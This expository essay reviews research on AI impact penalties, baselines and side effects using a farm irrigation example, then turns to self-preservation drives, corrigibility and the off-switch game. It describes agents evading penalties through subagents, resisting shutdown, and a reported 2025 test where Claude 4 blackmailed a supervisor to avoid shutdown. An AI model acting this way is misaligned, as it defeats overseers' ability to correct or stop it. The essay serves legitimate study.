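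Surprisingly, random auxiliary goals worked. The researchers gave every state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1 for each of 30 goals, and in the test with the box, five goals were enough. Their explanation is that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves it, including goals the designers care about but forgot to mention. This is plausible for vases, but no choice of auxiliary goals will protect the neighbour's well if the controller's model of the farm leaves out groundwater.

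The agent with the full method passed all five small tests, an agent without a penalty passed two, and one with relative reachability passed three. The agents also used different baselines and only one was penalised for gains, so the comparison does not show that attainable utility is the better measure. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same design choices. The successful agent had a perfect model of its small world, and a version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

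### The SafeLife experiments

The worlds in these tests had only a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Changing one cell can therefore affect cells far away.

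In SafeLife, an agent moves around a grid and adds or removes living cells. It earns points for creating patterns in blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing and are easy to destroy. Some levels contain "spawners", which keep creating yellow cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by comparing the final positions of the green cells with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. They kept this score out of training because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

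They trained some agents without a penalty and others with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, which is a simple count of changes. The agents then played 100 levels of each type, ten times each. The first number in each cell of the table is the share of the task completed, and the second is the damage to green cells as a share of the possible maximum:

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
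|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 |
| Create patterns, spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

Without spawners, a λ of 1 reduced the damage by 30–40% and only slightly reduced how much of the task the agents completed. With spawners, the agents gave up most of the task before they became safe, and some did new damage. On the removal task with spawners, a λ of 0.5 raised the disturbance to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the penalty used the starting state as its baseline and agents destroyed new cells to return the board to it. On another task, where the agent only had to reach an exit, a λ of just 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making the agent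 any safer.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary goal, produced as follows:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. Making this number high became the auxiliary goal.
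2. For a million steps, the agent learned how well it could achieve that goal from different situations.
3. For another 3.9 million steps, it learned the actual task with the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The gradual rise gave the agent time to learn the task before side effects became expensive. If λ is too high early on, the agent simply learns to do nothing. Compared with an agent that used the same learning method without a penalty, the results were:

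| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About equal |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Create patterns, spawners | 39% as many | 11% higher |

The last result is the most impressive, because an agent penalised for changed cells usually earned nothing on that task. On the three tasks without spawners, however, penalising changed cells prevented at least as many side effects as the newer method, but the agent earned less reward. The penalty works well there because nothing changes by itself, so the agent causes nearly every change to the green cells.

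The newer method should interfere less with useful work, because it penalises changes lightly if the agent can easily undo them. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always get from either of two situations to the other within k steps, the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two situations by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the attainable utility of such a goal is at most 100. A change that takes one step to reverse can alter it by at most 1, and a change that takes ten steps to reverse can alter it by at most about 9.6. An agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back later for only a small penalty.

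These results call for caution because the researchers tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on, and the benefit varied with the set of levels. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Four or eight auxiliary goals also worked worse than one. If the method works because a wide range of goals covers whatever people care about, more goals should help, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why they did not. The penalty also affects what the agent learns, so it does not prevent damaging mistakes during training.

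### From games to language-model agents

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, and trained a separate safety agent in the hope that its knowledge of side effects would carry over to new tasks. But progress outside simulated worlds has been slow. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds. The main obstacle, he argues, is that the agent must observe the state of the world, which no agent can do fully in an open-ended setting. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take by itself, since anyone can count those.

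That criticism is largely fair. SafeLife has far more states than the first gridworlds, but it is still a grid that the researchers could simulate perfectly to find out what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can do for a real river valley. For agents based on language models, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the general form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the value functions with arbitrary scorers, such as smaller models, and adjusts λ during use.

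The experiments also provide little evidence about damage that takes years. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents used a discount factor of 0.97, which gives an effect 100 steps away less than 5% of its full weight. If each step were a day on the farm, losing the aquifer in fifty years would barely affect the penalty.

### Choosing λ

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest thinking of λ roughly as how strongly the designers suspect that their reward is wrong. This is helpful, but it doesn't give a value for λ. The same λ also means different things under different formulas. The 2020 version of attainable utility preservation averages the changes over the goals and has no scale, so the penalty for filling the pond would be 9/3 = 3 instead of 0.3. The controller would then fill it only if λ were below about 0.33.

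In the earlier version's gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. If the three values of 10 all fall to 0, the scaled penalty is 30/30, or 1. An agent that earned 1 for reaching the goal therefore got 1 − λ in total, and with λ above 1 it never finished the task.

An apparently cautious procedure is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This worked in the small gridworlds, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may fail with a powerful AI. The designers could lower λ a million times without effect, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and make the AI behave dangerously.

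The farm shows how this could happen. Suppose the controller could also take over every pump in the district. This would earn a reward of 10 and raise its attainable utility on each auxiliary goal from 10 to 30, for a penalty of 60/30, or 2. The takeover's total reward would be 10 − 2λ, which is positive when λ is below 5. Filling the pond has a positive total reward only when λ is below 3.3, and at those values the takeover's total is higher, so no value of λ makes the controller choose the pond.

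A limit on the task reward solves this particular problem. If the controller can never earn more than 1, the takeover is worth 1 − 2λ and filling the pond is worth 1 − 0.3λ, so filling the pond is better for every λ above zero. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend such a limit, set low enough that the AI can nearly reach it without great difficulty. But if filling the pond earned only 0.9, the takeover would again be better for any λ below about 0.06. Designers therefore need to know how much reward the modest plan can earn before they rely on the limit.

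Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a safe range always exists. People would notice that an advanced AI had done something, and the news might influence economic policy or the development of other AIs. If the AI could predict this, even a trivial action would count as high impact.

Researchers can choose λ using information that designers outside the laboratory lack. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a measure of true performance that the agent never saw. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties, but a designer who could measure every unwanted side effect would have little need for the penalty. Turner and colleagues came closer to realistic conditions on SafeLife, where they tuned their settings on one easy task and then used them on the other three. Designers may also be under pressure to choose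 a low λ because, as Turner and colleagues point out, developers may cut corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors if the penalty reduces performance.

### When a large change is a good one

A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. Suppose the controller could channel floodwater into the aquifer, raising its attainable utilities from 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 16 and 13. The changes are again 0, 6 and 3, so the controller receives the same 0.3 penalty for refilling the neighbour's well as it did for draining it when it filled the pond.

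Armstrong and Levinstein give a more dramatic example, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and a low-impact AI refuses to aim the laser that could deflect it. Their solution uses two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate. Each acts as if the other were switched off and the laser would miss regardless of its own answer. Together, the two coordinates aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. This only works if neither AI finds out that the other is running, so it would be hard to use with robots that move around and observe each other.

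They also suggest leaving the intended effect out of the penalty. This is easier than listing the harms, because people usually know what good they want from a machine much better than they know all the harm it might do. For the controller, the designers could exempt any rise in the aquifer. But the penalty no longer protects against harm from whatever is exempted. If the designers exempt the content of an AI's messages, for instance, the penalty won't prevent it from sending a dangerous one.

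If the penalty counted only losses, the agent could refill the aquifer or make any other improvement without being penalised. But it could also disable its off-switch or take over the district's pumps, which increases all three attainable utilities. Penalising gains as well would discourage this, but it would also make the agent reluctant to improve things. It also leaves a loophole, described by Naiff and Goel, that penalties on losses do not have. The agent can build a second machine and let that machine gain the power, which the penalty may miss because it measures only what the first agent could achieve.

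The alternative is to make the penalty depend on values, for example by giving more weight to the states or goals that people care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback. Option value in economics already works this way, because it counts a lost option only to the extent that somebody might later want to use it. Losing a wetland that could be worth 20 units therefore counts for more than losing a parking space that nobody will miss, whereas a plain average over states gives both losses equal weight.

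Choosing weights brings back part of the problem that impact penalties were supposed to avoid. If the designers forget to give the aquifer a weight, the controller has no more reason to protect it than if they had left it out of the reward. Designers who knew the correct weight for everything could put those weights into the reward and wouldn't need a penalty. A sensible compromise is to give some weight to every loss, and much more to losses that people already know are serious. The controller would then have a strong reason to protect the neighbour's well and a weaker reason to protect things nobody has thought of, if its model of the farm includes them.

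## Choosing a baseline, and effects that arrive late

Designers who know what they want to protect still have to decide what to compare the agent's effects with. If the aquifer has fallen by 20 units since last spring, the cause may be the controller, a dry winter or another farm's pumps. A penalty needs a baseline to tell these apart, and researchers have mostly used three:

| Baseline | Designers compare the present with | Typical failure |
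|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began work | the agent stops changes that other people make |
| Never acted | the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start | the agent undoes the benefits of its own work |
| Last action skipped | the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action | the agent ignores harm that it has already set in motion |

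### Taking away the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a gridworld version of a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, one square for each action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so under this baseline the person's meal counts as irreversible damage. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty knocked the dish off the belt before the person could eat it.

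This is called interference, which means the agent departs from the default course of events for some reason other than its task. The cruder penalty, which measures only how hard it is to get back to the start, didn't cause interference here, but only by luck. The agent could never get back to the start, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

On the farm, a starting-state baseline would give the controller a reason to hold the aquifer at its original level, but also a reason to stop the neighbour from digging a pond. If the farmer had already drained half the aquifer before installing the controller, the baseline would be a half-empty aquifer.

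### Putting the vase back on the belt

The never-acted baseline prevents interference in the restaurant, since the person would have eaten the sushi without the agent too. But it fails in another gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it until the episode ends. With five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

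Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting. Two penalties reliably prevented it because they counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty for it and had nothing to offset.

Offsetting could do more damage on the farm. Suppose the controller keeps an orchard alive through a drought and earns a reward for each unit of water delivered. The trees would have died without the controller, so once it has collected the season's reward, the penalty gives it a reason to let them die.

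### The door and the wind

With the last-action baseline, the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the step when it also earns the reward. Putting the vase back would be a new change with a new penalty, so the agent leaves it where it is. All eight penalties passed both the sushi and the vase tests with this baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, can miss effects that arrive late. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty.

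The usual remedy is to run the agent's model forward twice at every step, once from the present state and once from the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped its latest action. In both runs the agent does nothing further. The vase breaks only in the first run, so the agent is penalized for the difference as soon as it lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two runs at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later moment, weighting the moment k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ.

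*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with another example that even a perfect simulation doesn't solve the whole problem. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. When the agent opens the door, the simulation shows the broken vase and the agent is penalized, whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also leave the vase to break, so walking away adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no incentive to close the door, which takes effort and earns no reward.

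*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Krakovna under her online name, describes a similar problem that could kill someone. A car has accelerated towards a red light and a pedestrian. If it does nothing, it keeps moving, so the collision has become the default and the penalty gives the car no reason to brake.

Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting that people want from the agent. The never-acted baseline would encourage them, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home. But this baseline also encourages the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt, while the last-action baseline discourages good and bad offsetting alike. Whether offsetting is good depends on whether the effect being offset was part of the task's purpose. Saving the vase was the purpose of the conveyor belt task,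 but the agent opened the door only to get to the shop.

### A ten-year simulation of the farm

The aquifer is harder to protect than the vase because no single action destroys it. Suppose the controller pumps 40 units in the first year, which lowers the aquifer from 1,000 units to 980. A simulation in which the controller then does nothing shows the aquifer full again a year later. Running it for a century wouldn't help, because the simulated pumps never start again. Simulations run in later years show that pumping delays the refill by only a year or two. They don't show permanent damage until year 50, when the controller is about to pump out the last of the water.

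Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe this weakness in general terms. An agent that jumps in such a simulation can't prepare to land, because it isn't allowed any further actions. They suggest letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy instead.

On the farm, this means the simulated controller keeps pumping 40 units a year. A ten-year simulation then shows the aquifer falling from 1,000 units to 800, but not the rock compacting in year 50. Ten-year simulations don't reach that year until the start of year 41, when only 200 units are left. The controller could still prevent the compaction by halving its pumping, but the neighbour's well might have been dry for years by then. A fifty-year simulation would have shown the compaction on the first day.

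A longer simulation helps only if the model is right and the later years carry enough weight. If the model treats the aquifer as a tank that always refills, even a hundred-year run will show that rain could refill it once it is empty. With the weighting used by Krakovna and colleagues and one step per year, the years from 50 onwards together carry γ⁵⁰ of the total weight, which is about 61% if γ is 0.99 but 8% if γ is 0.95.

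### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Krakovna and colleagues introduced the future-tasks method in 2020. It is based on the idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. The method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for how well it could carry out a future task, averaged over many possible tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and the designers don't have to specify which states they care about.

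By itself, this reward would bring back interference, since an agent that takes the sushi keeps every future task that involves sushi. To prevent this, the method imagines a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. Where chance plays no part, and apart from a factor that spreads the reward over the steps of the current task, the extra reward is

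β × average over future tasks of γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the agent would need for the task, n′ is the number the reference agent would need, and β is the weight of future tasks. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the reference agent could put flowers in the vase in 5 steps. An agent that could also do it in 5 steps gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for that task. An agent that has broken the vase gets nothing. An agent that has moved closer and needs only 2 steps still gets 0.59, so it gains nothing by being better placed than the default. The reference agent can never reach the sushi once the person has eaten it, so the credit for that task is zero whatever the real agent does, and the real agent has no reason to take the dish.

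This also gives a short proof that the method avoids interference in deterministic environments. The larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no behaviour can earn more extra reward than following the default policy. In these environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline in which the agent never acted, but it adds a reason for measuring impact this way.

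Krakovna and colleagues compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They tested it on the sushi belt, a vase, a box that could get stuck in a corner, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins among two or three boxes. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
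|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly but ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward, which is a modest result for such a small world.

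In their earlier experiments, the researchers chose β using a measure of true performance that the agent never saw. This time they chose it more realistically, taking the highest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. A designer outside the laboratory could do the same without knowing which side effects to look for.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to robots that move blocks, adding the expected effort of later tasks to the effort of the current one. In one example, a robot that considers only its current task moves a white block out of its way onto the blue region, then has to move it again because the next task needs that space. The robot that plans ahead puts the block on the white region at once, which takes slightly more effort at first. This works when designers know roughly which tasks are coming, as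 they might in a warehouse. They are less likely to know what people in the valley will want from the aquifer in fifty years.

### When to undo an effect

The future-tasks method gives an agent a reason to close the front door, because the reference agent has done nothing since the beginning. But the method doesn't by itself stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward for that, and suggest rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for removing it. The farmer could likewise reward the controller for living trees instead of for water delivered.

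Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task is done. Many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The last objection seems the most serious for a machine meant to run for decades, although any agent that earns rewards over a long period has some incentive to avoid being switched off.

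Vika's post suggests another solution for tasks with infrequent rewards, which is to restart the never-acted baseline from the current state each time the agent earns one. After the rescue, the baseline contains a safe vase, and putting it back on the belt would count as damage. But the restart also makes any earlier damage part of the new baseline. If a controller earned a reward every year, its baseline would restart each time, and no baseline would reflect how far the aquifer had fallen since the beginning.

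Lindner and colleagues prefer to separate the effects with a causal model. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. It could close the door, because reaching the shop didn't cause the door to be open, but it couldn't return the vase to the belt. This is the most direct answer to the problem, but it requires a causal model of the task setting and a distinct goal. They leave open how to extend it to continuous work such as irrigation.

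### When doing nothing is dangerous

Each of these methods also needs a safe default, and doing nothing is not always safe. A car whose driver does nothing on a winding road will crash, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that if this crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A machine that runs a hospital's ventilators has the same problem, since almost any mistake looks harmless compared with switching them off. Designers could write a better default, such as "follow the road", but they would need one for each kind of work. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for continuous control.

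Researchers disagree about how the baseline should treat chance events. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone on those occasions and to avoid breaking the vase on the others. They would compare the agent's behaviour with what this person was actually going to do, but they don't know how to find that out except in a simulation. Lindner and colleagues object to comparing exact histories. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any movement eventually changes everything, so every action would appear to have an enormous effect. A penalty strong enough to keep the agent from causing a hurricane would also keep it from moving at all. Following Armstrong and Levinstein, they suggest comparing probabilities, so that an action counts only if it makes some outcome more or less likely.

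Probabilities seem the better choice for a farm, because nobody knows how much rain will fall in year 30, but a model can estimate how pumping changes the risk of an empty aquifer. But they would work badly for the person and the vase. The vase survives on average, so the agent would have a reason to stop the person about to break it.

Even a good baseline doesn't show which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising λ would eventually shut the plant down, while lowering it would leave the danger in place. They suggest, among other things, that a large penalty should prompt the system to ask a person what to do. This would suit slow damage on the farm, where forecast soil compaction might justify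 one question a year, provided somebody also asked the neighbour.

### Baselines since 2025

Recent work has mostly kept the existing baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the last-action baseline in a gridworld based on a Chinese story, in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent learns from experience how well it could achieve a set of random goals after each action. It receives a penalty if acting would leave it worse off than doing nothing. A second term estimates how the action would affect another person by applying the same learned values to that person's position.

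In the simplest version, with nobody in the vat, 4% of vats survived without the penalty and over 99% survived with it. When a person was trapped inside, the penalty alone made the agent leave them there in all but 0.3% of cases. Adding the second term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. An agent with neither term also rescued 98.7%, but only because the vat stood on its shortest route. In the two layouts where the rescue required a detour, that agent rescued nobody in one and 3.5% of people in the other.

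The second term partly solves the open-door problem. It counts gains as well as losses, so the agent might close the door if somebody at home would otherwise lose the vase. In an empty house, walking away and doing nothing would both leave the vase broken, so the agent would still receive no penalty. Tong and colleagues say their test world is not complex enough, and it has no slow effects like those in an aquifer.

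Overman and Bayati keep one fixed baseline action and adjust λ during use, which lets them guarantee a limit on how often bad outcomes occur over the long run. This could be valuable for mistakes that show up quickly. It is less useful for protecting an aquifer, which can be destroyed only once, because the adjustment depends on learning from outcomes.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that work on side effects still usually uses doing nothing as the point of comparison. It also describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021, which uses an agent that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy meant it for judging performance, but as a baseline for impact it would work for the winding road, because a human driver would steer. On the farm, it would not count any harm the farmer would have done by hand, including emptying the aquifer.

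### Letting another machine do it

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can get round some impact penalties by building a second machine, which researchers call a subagent. In the series of posts *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong examines how subagents can defeat impact penalties.

Suppose the irrigation controller has an attainable utility penalty that counts gains as well as losses in its ability to achieve other goals. Taking over every pump in the district would increase that ability, so the penalty would be large. Instead, the controller writes a second program that takes over the pumps and sends extra water to the farm. Because the program doesn't accept the controller's commands, the controller's own ability to achieve other goals need not rise. The program could also leave the controller just enough water and equipment to keep that ability from falling. The penalty for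 writing the program is then small. With a last-action baseline, the controller gets no penalty for what the program does later, because the pumping would continue whether or not the controller acted.

A penalty on changes to the world is harder to avoid in this way. Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal compares the world with one in which the AI was never switched on, so capturing a district's pumps would count no matter how many programs the controller acted through. But designers would again have to choose which features of the world to track. Extending the other penalties to subagents would require defining a subagent, and it's hard to see where that definition should stop. A copied program clearly qualifies, but the controller might get the same result by persuading the farmer to buy more pumps.

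## Damage to the system itself

Designers mostly use impact penalties to protect things outside the machine, but a machine can also damage itself. The irrigation controller might burn out a pump, overwrite its own records or trip the circuit breaker that powers its computer. Self-maintenance, or keeping itself in working order, doesn't require a system to try to go on existing or to resist people who want to switch it off. Many researchers worry about that kind of excessive self-protection rather than about machines damaging themselves.

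NASA's Cassini spacecraft, for example, orbited Saturn for 13 years and put itself into a protective "safe mode" when it detected a fault. In 2017, nearly out of fuel, it followed commands to plunge into the planet and burn up, so that it could never crash into a moon that might harbour life. Its thrusters kept its antenna pointed at Earth until the atmosphere overpowered them. A laptop that turns itself off when it overheats even protects itself by shutting down.

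A system can also preserve itself without limiting the damage it suffers. A controller that copies its software to a distant server continues to exist, but its pumps keep overheating. A badly damaged controller might also resist shutdown just when the farmer most needs to switch it off.

### The anvil problem

Even an extremely capable agent can fail to protect itself. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. It would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because the calculation would never finish.

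AIXI stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game. It sends actions and receives observations and rewards, and nothing in the game can harm the player. AIXI considers only programs that a computer can run, and no computer can run AIXI, so none of those programs can contain it. It therefore can't represent that its thinking happens inside a particular machine and would stop if that machine broke. Researchers call this the anvil problem, because AIXI might drop an anvil on the machine to see what happens. AIXI could learn from small accidents that broken parts reduce its reward, but it could not learn from a fatal one.

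Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the realistic alternative "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of its world, smaller than that world and made of the same materials. Every real machine is embedded, but engineers can still train one as if it weren't. Suppose the controller is trained on a simulated farm where its computer never loses power. On the real farm, the computer shares a circuit with the pumps. The controller may start every pump at once and cut off its own power, because running the pumps never affected its power in training.

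In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI whose code was part of the world and could be overwritten. The agents could also feed themselves false observations, so a reward-seeking agent could give itself the maximum reward at every step. Only damage to its code could then reduce its total reward. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable conditions, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive. Correcting an agent's failure to account for its own destruction can therefore make it too focused on preserving itself.

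### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more games. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

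The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent will achieve its goal less well if it is switched off.
2. It can predict this.
3. It is able to do something to stay on.
4. It does whatever best serves its goal, and nothing else it values outweighs staying on.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives only the first premise and the conclusion, but the argument needs all four premises to be true. A robot whose only goal is to play one game loses nothing by being switched off after the game. A robot whose goal is for good chess to be played also loses nothing if its replacement plays better. An agent that plans only a short way ahead may give no weight to what it would do next week. Omohundro lists three exceptions, but they concern a different drive, the tendency of agents to keep their goals unchanged. For instance, an agent might delete part of its goal to save storage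 if it never expected to need that part.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on can serve one while obstructing another. A controller that wants to deliver water and respect the farmer's wishes has a reason to stay on and a reason to stop when the farmer says so. What it does depends on how much weight each reason has, which Omohundro's argument doesn't settle. The argument does show why a simple goal is dangerous. If the controller cares only about delivering water, it has the same reason to block the off-switch as to grease the pumps, since both keep the water flowing.

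### A physical argument

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* gives a different reason to expect self-protection. The paper defines intelligence as a ratio:

χ = W ÷ I

W is the useful work a system does on the world. I is the information, in nats, that the system processes irreversibly while doing that work, for example by erasing a record (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A system that destroys internal structure it still needs has to rebuild it. Rebuilding adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to I for each yes-or-no distinction, which lowers χ if W stays the same.

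Suppose the controller does 1,000 units of work and processes 100 nats, so χ is 10. If it loses ten yes-or-no records and has to relearn them, I rises to about 106.9 and χ falls to about 9.4. The proof is valid but establishes little, because it assumes that the system needs what it lost and gains nothing by losing it. If losing the records had let the controller do 1,100 units of work instead, χ would have risen to about 10.3, even with the relearning.

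The paper then claims that intelligent systems have a strong bias towards preserving their own structure, but its proof shows only that self-damage is inefficient. The claimed bias depends on a conjecture that physics drives systems to maximise the work they do. Inefficient machines are common, and the proof doesn't rule out building more of them. The paper also proposes separate limits on how much work a system may do, so it doesn't treat efficiency as sufficient for safety. It warns that a system running too close to its maximum efficiency has no spare capacity for correcting errors and repairing itself.

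### Accepting correction

The third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics tells a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with obeying people or keeping them from harm. In the story *Runaround* (1942), a robot receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers had strengthened its third law because the robot was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where obedience and self-protection balance. A strict ranking of the laws would have avoided this, but they acted as competing weights, much like the terms in a reward.

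Researchers call an AI system "corrigible" if it accepts correction. As Thorstad recounts, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions in 2015. A corrigible system:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as an off-switch, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

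The third condition requires the machine to look after the parts that let people stop it. This is a form of self-maintenance, so corrigibility doesn't require a machine to neglect itself.

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that leaving an off-switch alone is hard to reconcile with ordinary rational choice. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off-switch will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it is on, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is off. It leaves the switch alone only if it has no preference between the two. Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the switch as such. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but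 prefer to stop if someone has asked it to. A request also gives the agent information, since people seldom ask a machine to stop without a reason.

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, makes this last point precise. The controller is considering a plan whose value to the farmer, U, it doesn't know. It can go ahead, switch itself off for a value of 0, or let the farmer decide. A farmer who knows U and never makes a mistake will allow the plan only if U is positive, so

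value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. Deferring is strictly better whenever the controller thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

Suppose the controller gives the plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and deferring to a perfect farmer is worth 8. If the farmer makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than going ahead if e is below one in three. But if the controller is 99% sure that the plan is good, the farmer's error rate has to be below about 2%. A machine that is very confident in its plan, rightly or wrongly, therefore has little reason to defer to a fallible owner.

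The result also assumes that the controller's goal is to do whatever the farmer wants. If it had its own fixed goal, the farmer's decision would give it no information relevant to that goal. But a controller that follows the farmer's wishes will let the farmer approve a plan that dries up the neighbour's well.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to be neutral about how long they run, but still to do well in whatever time they have. Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a small gridworld in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, no matter how many coins the long run offers. Neutrality could also weaken self-maintenance. If greasing a bearing does nothing except make the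 pump last longer, a neutral controller has no reason to do it unless the designers make it part of the job.

### Shutdown experiments

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 4 in a fictional company. Emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

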